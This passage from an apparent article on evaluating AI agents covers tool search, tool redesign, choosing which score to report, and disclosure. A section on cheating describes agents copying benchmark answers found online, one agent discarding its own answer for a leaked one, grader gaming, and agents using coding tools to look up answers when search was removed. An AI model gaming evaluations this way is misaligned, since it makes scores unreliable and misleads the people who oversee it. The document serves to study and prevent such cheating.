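Hiding tools in groups can also make them hard to find. When a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into another branch, the model often opened several wrong groups before finding the merge tool. GitHub therefore added a step that compares the user's request with the tools' descriptions and loads the most likely matches in advance. In benchmarks with this step, the tool the model needed was already visible 94.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the fixed default list.

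Anthropic instead gives the model a tool for searching the other tools. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup in which the definitions of more than 50 tools take up about 72,000 tokens. With tool search, the model starts with the search tool's definition, which takes about 500 tokens, and the definitions of the three to five tools it finds add about 3,000 more.

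In Anthropic's internal tests with large toolsets, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it started with fewer errors, but tool search still cut its errors by 42%, compared with 49% for Opus 4. Anthropic expects less benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools, have short tool definitions, or need every tool in every session.

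Tool search can also distort a removal experiment if the evaluator doesn't know it is on. It is on by default in Claude Code, with some exceptions. An evaluator who gives one arm 100 extra tools might find no harm only because the model never saw most of their definitions.

### Repairing the tool

Hiding a badly designed tool only delays the problem until the agent finds the tool. *Let Agents Design How They Search* (An, Jung et al., 2026) presents SearchWeaver, a system that redesigns the tools an agent uses to search a fixed collection of documents.

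The agent was GPT-5.4-nano, which started with a shell and a file reader. Claude Opus 5.5 read its transcripts and scores, then rewrote the agent's tools, instructions and any prebuilt indexes. After ten rounds, the researchers took the version that did best on a set of tuning questions and tested it on different ones.

The two benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus, which has difficult questions about a collection of web pages, and BRIGHT, which scores how well the agent ranks relevant documents, out of 100. For BrowseComp-Plus, the redesigned tools included an index of page titles, plus commands to find a page by name, locate a passage in it, and check a name against the clues in the question.

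| What the agent had | BrowseComp-Plus | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword search tool | 47.5% | 39.0 |
| A shell and a file reader | 71.6% | 45.7 |
| A shell and a file reader, with optimized instructions | 75.6% | 52.0 |
| Redesigned tools and instructions | 78.4% | 55.0 |

The redesigned tools did better than both the keyword search tool and the shell. An evaluator who compared only those two might conclude that this agent is better off without a search tool. Similarly, SWE-agent did better with summary search than with no search tool, but worse with one-at-a-time search.

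Optimized instructions alone produced more than half of the improvement over the shell, and they are much easier to add than new tools. The rest of the gain may not come entirely from better tool design, because the redesigned tools could use ready-made keyword and semantic search systems that were unavailable to the instructions-only agent.

The redesigned tools also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model they weren't built for. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 60.9% with the shell to 73.9% with the redesigned tools, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to one model.

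Much smaller repairs can also help. When Anthropic added example calls to its tool definitions, accuracy on complicated inputs rose from 72% to 90% in internal tests. The examples show conventions that a list of inputs can leave unclear, such as how to write a date.

For tools with very long outputs, Anthropic lets the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the result it needs. This cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, and accuracy on an internal information-retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

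A repair needs the same kind of confirmation as a removal. Anthropic used a held-out test set to compare human-written Slack tools with versions that Claude had optimized.

### Which score to report

Changing the toolset changes the agent, so the same model may have several valid scores. Which one to report depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

An evaluator who wants an upper estimate of what a model can do can legitimately choose the best toolset for each model, because an attacker could do the same. The final score should come from the test set. That score still reflects only the best toolset the evaluator tried, and someone with more time might find a better one.

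An evaluator measuring how well a deployed product works should test it with the tools customers get, including any that hurt performance. A score without those tools would describe a different product. The evaluator can separately report how removing a tool changes the score, so that the developer can improve the product. If users can turn tools off or add their own, an assessment of potential misuse also needs an upper estimate of what the product can do.

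Ranking models is harder because the choice of toolset can decide the winner. Fan and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Verified give three different pictures of the same two models:

| Toolset | Nemotron-3 550B | Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools for both | 65.8% | 68.6% | Mistral by 2.8 points |
| Shell only for both | 69.4% | 45.4% | Nemotron by 24.0 points |
| The better toolset for each | 69.4% | 68.6% | Nemotron by 0.8 points |

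When every model uses the same toolset, other researchers can easily repeat the comparison, and the evaluator can't favor one model by spending more time on its setup. But no toolset is neutral, because a model can have an advantage with tools like the ones it trained on.

Tailoring the tools gives each model a fairer chance to show its ability, but the ranking then depends partly on the evaluator's skill. To keep the effort equal, the evaluator can try the same list of toolsets on every model, with the same development tasks and the same number of runs.

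The choice depends on whether coping with an awkward tool is part of the ability being ranked. It is part of that ability for a company that wants a model to work with its existing software, but not for a researcher who wants to compare how well models can program. An evaluator who has already run every model with several toolsets can publish both rankings with almost no extra work.

In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that grading should always be the same for every model, but that how far to standardize prompts and settings depends on the goal. The network formally excludes agent evaluations from the guide's scope but notes that many of the guide's practices apply to them.

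### Tools that help the agent cheat

Removing a tool that gives the agent an unintended shortcut lowers the score but can make it more valid. The removal may also take away legitimate ability.

CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Removing web search can reduce contamination. Preventing grader gaming usually requires a better grader, because the tools that let the agent cheat may also be ones it needs to do the task honestly.

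*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agents gained by finding a benchmark's answers online. The team tested three of Perplexity's search agents on benchmarks that included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent rejected its own answer and used the one it had found.

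When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it lowers the overall score by only half a point. Turning search off completely lowered scores far more. Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough agent, scored about three times as high on the exam with search as without it.

Sites other than Hugging Face may also have leaked answers. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered scores, though they stayed well above the scores without search. The later pages may have contained leaked answers, legitimate information or both.

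Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on any website. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and had another model check whether the pages it visited contained the answer:

| Benchmark | Correct, search off | Correct, search on | Questions with the answer found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
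| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |

Search improved the MedXpertQA score by 12 points, although the agent found explicit answers to less than 1% of the questions. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from legitimate research, unless the check missed many leaks. (On Medbullets, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified.)

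Leaks mattered more on MedMCQA. The agent got about 95% of questions right when it found the answer, and 84% when its search results pointed to benchmark-related sites but it found neither the question nor the answer. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, leaked answers account for about 2.5 of the 14.9 points that search added to the overall score.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those where its search results included no benchmark-related sites. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could account for at most 2 points.

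A high leak rate may inflate a score only slightly if the model can already answer most of the questions without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

These results suggest closing the leak rather than removing the search tool. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filters, because blocking one website leaves copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of pages. Removing the search tool may not stop the leak if the agent can reach the internet another way. In cybersecurity tests, CAISI found agents using coding tools to search online for the answers.

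An evaluator can estimate the size of the leak by comparing scores with unrestricted search, filtered search and no search. The difference between unrestricted and filtered search is the effect of the blocked pages, which may include some useful ones. The difference between filtered search and no search is mostly legitimate ability, plus the effect of any leaks the filters missed.

Even with filters, evaluators must decide what to do with runs in which the agent has already cheated. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

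METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Where possible, the evaluator should close the loophole and run the task again.

### What to disclose

Readers need to know about the toolsets that the evaluator rejected as well as the one behind the final score. The International Network recommends recording every setting tried, what changed, why, and how it affected the results. For an agent with a harmful documentation search tool, an invented record might look like this:

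| Toolset | Development tasks (200) | Test tasks (300) | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 58% | 59% | Reported as the product's score |
| No documentation search | 66% | 63% | Reported as the upper estimate, because it did best in development |
| Search with a new instruction | 63% | Not run | Rejected, because the agent still made too many searches |
| Search with shorter outputs | 65% | Not run | Rejected, because it was slightly worse than removal |

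The gain from removal is 8 points on the development tasks and 4 on the test tasks. Readers who saw only the 66% would overestimate the model, and they would need to know about the other toolsets to tell how much selection had taken place. The close result for shorter outputs suggests that a better repair might beat removal.

The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This split would work poorly for a tool-removal experiment. With 560 tasks in total, reserving a quarter for the final evaluation would give it 140 tasks, and only about a 30% chance of confirming the six-point gain in the earlier 100-task example.

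The report should also include the exact tool definitions, whether the scaffold loaded them from the start, and any instructions about them. For a search tool, it should list the blocked sites and the dates of the pages the agent could reach. If the agent cheated, the report should give the number of affected runs and the score under each way of counting them.

Publishing full transcripts would let others check all of this, and Han and colleagues recommend it for open-source agents. But they warn that shared search logs can spread a benchmark's questions and answers to new places online, where later agents may find them. For benchmarks with private answers, giving auditors controlled access to the transcripts may be safer.
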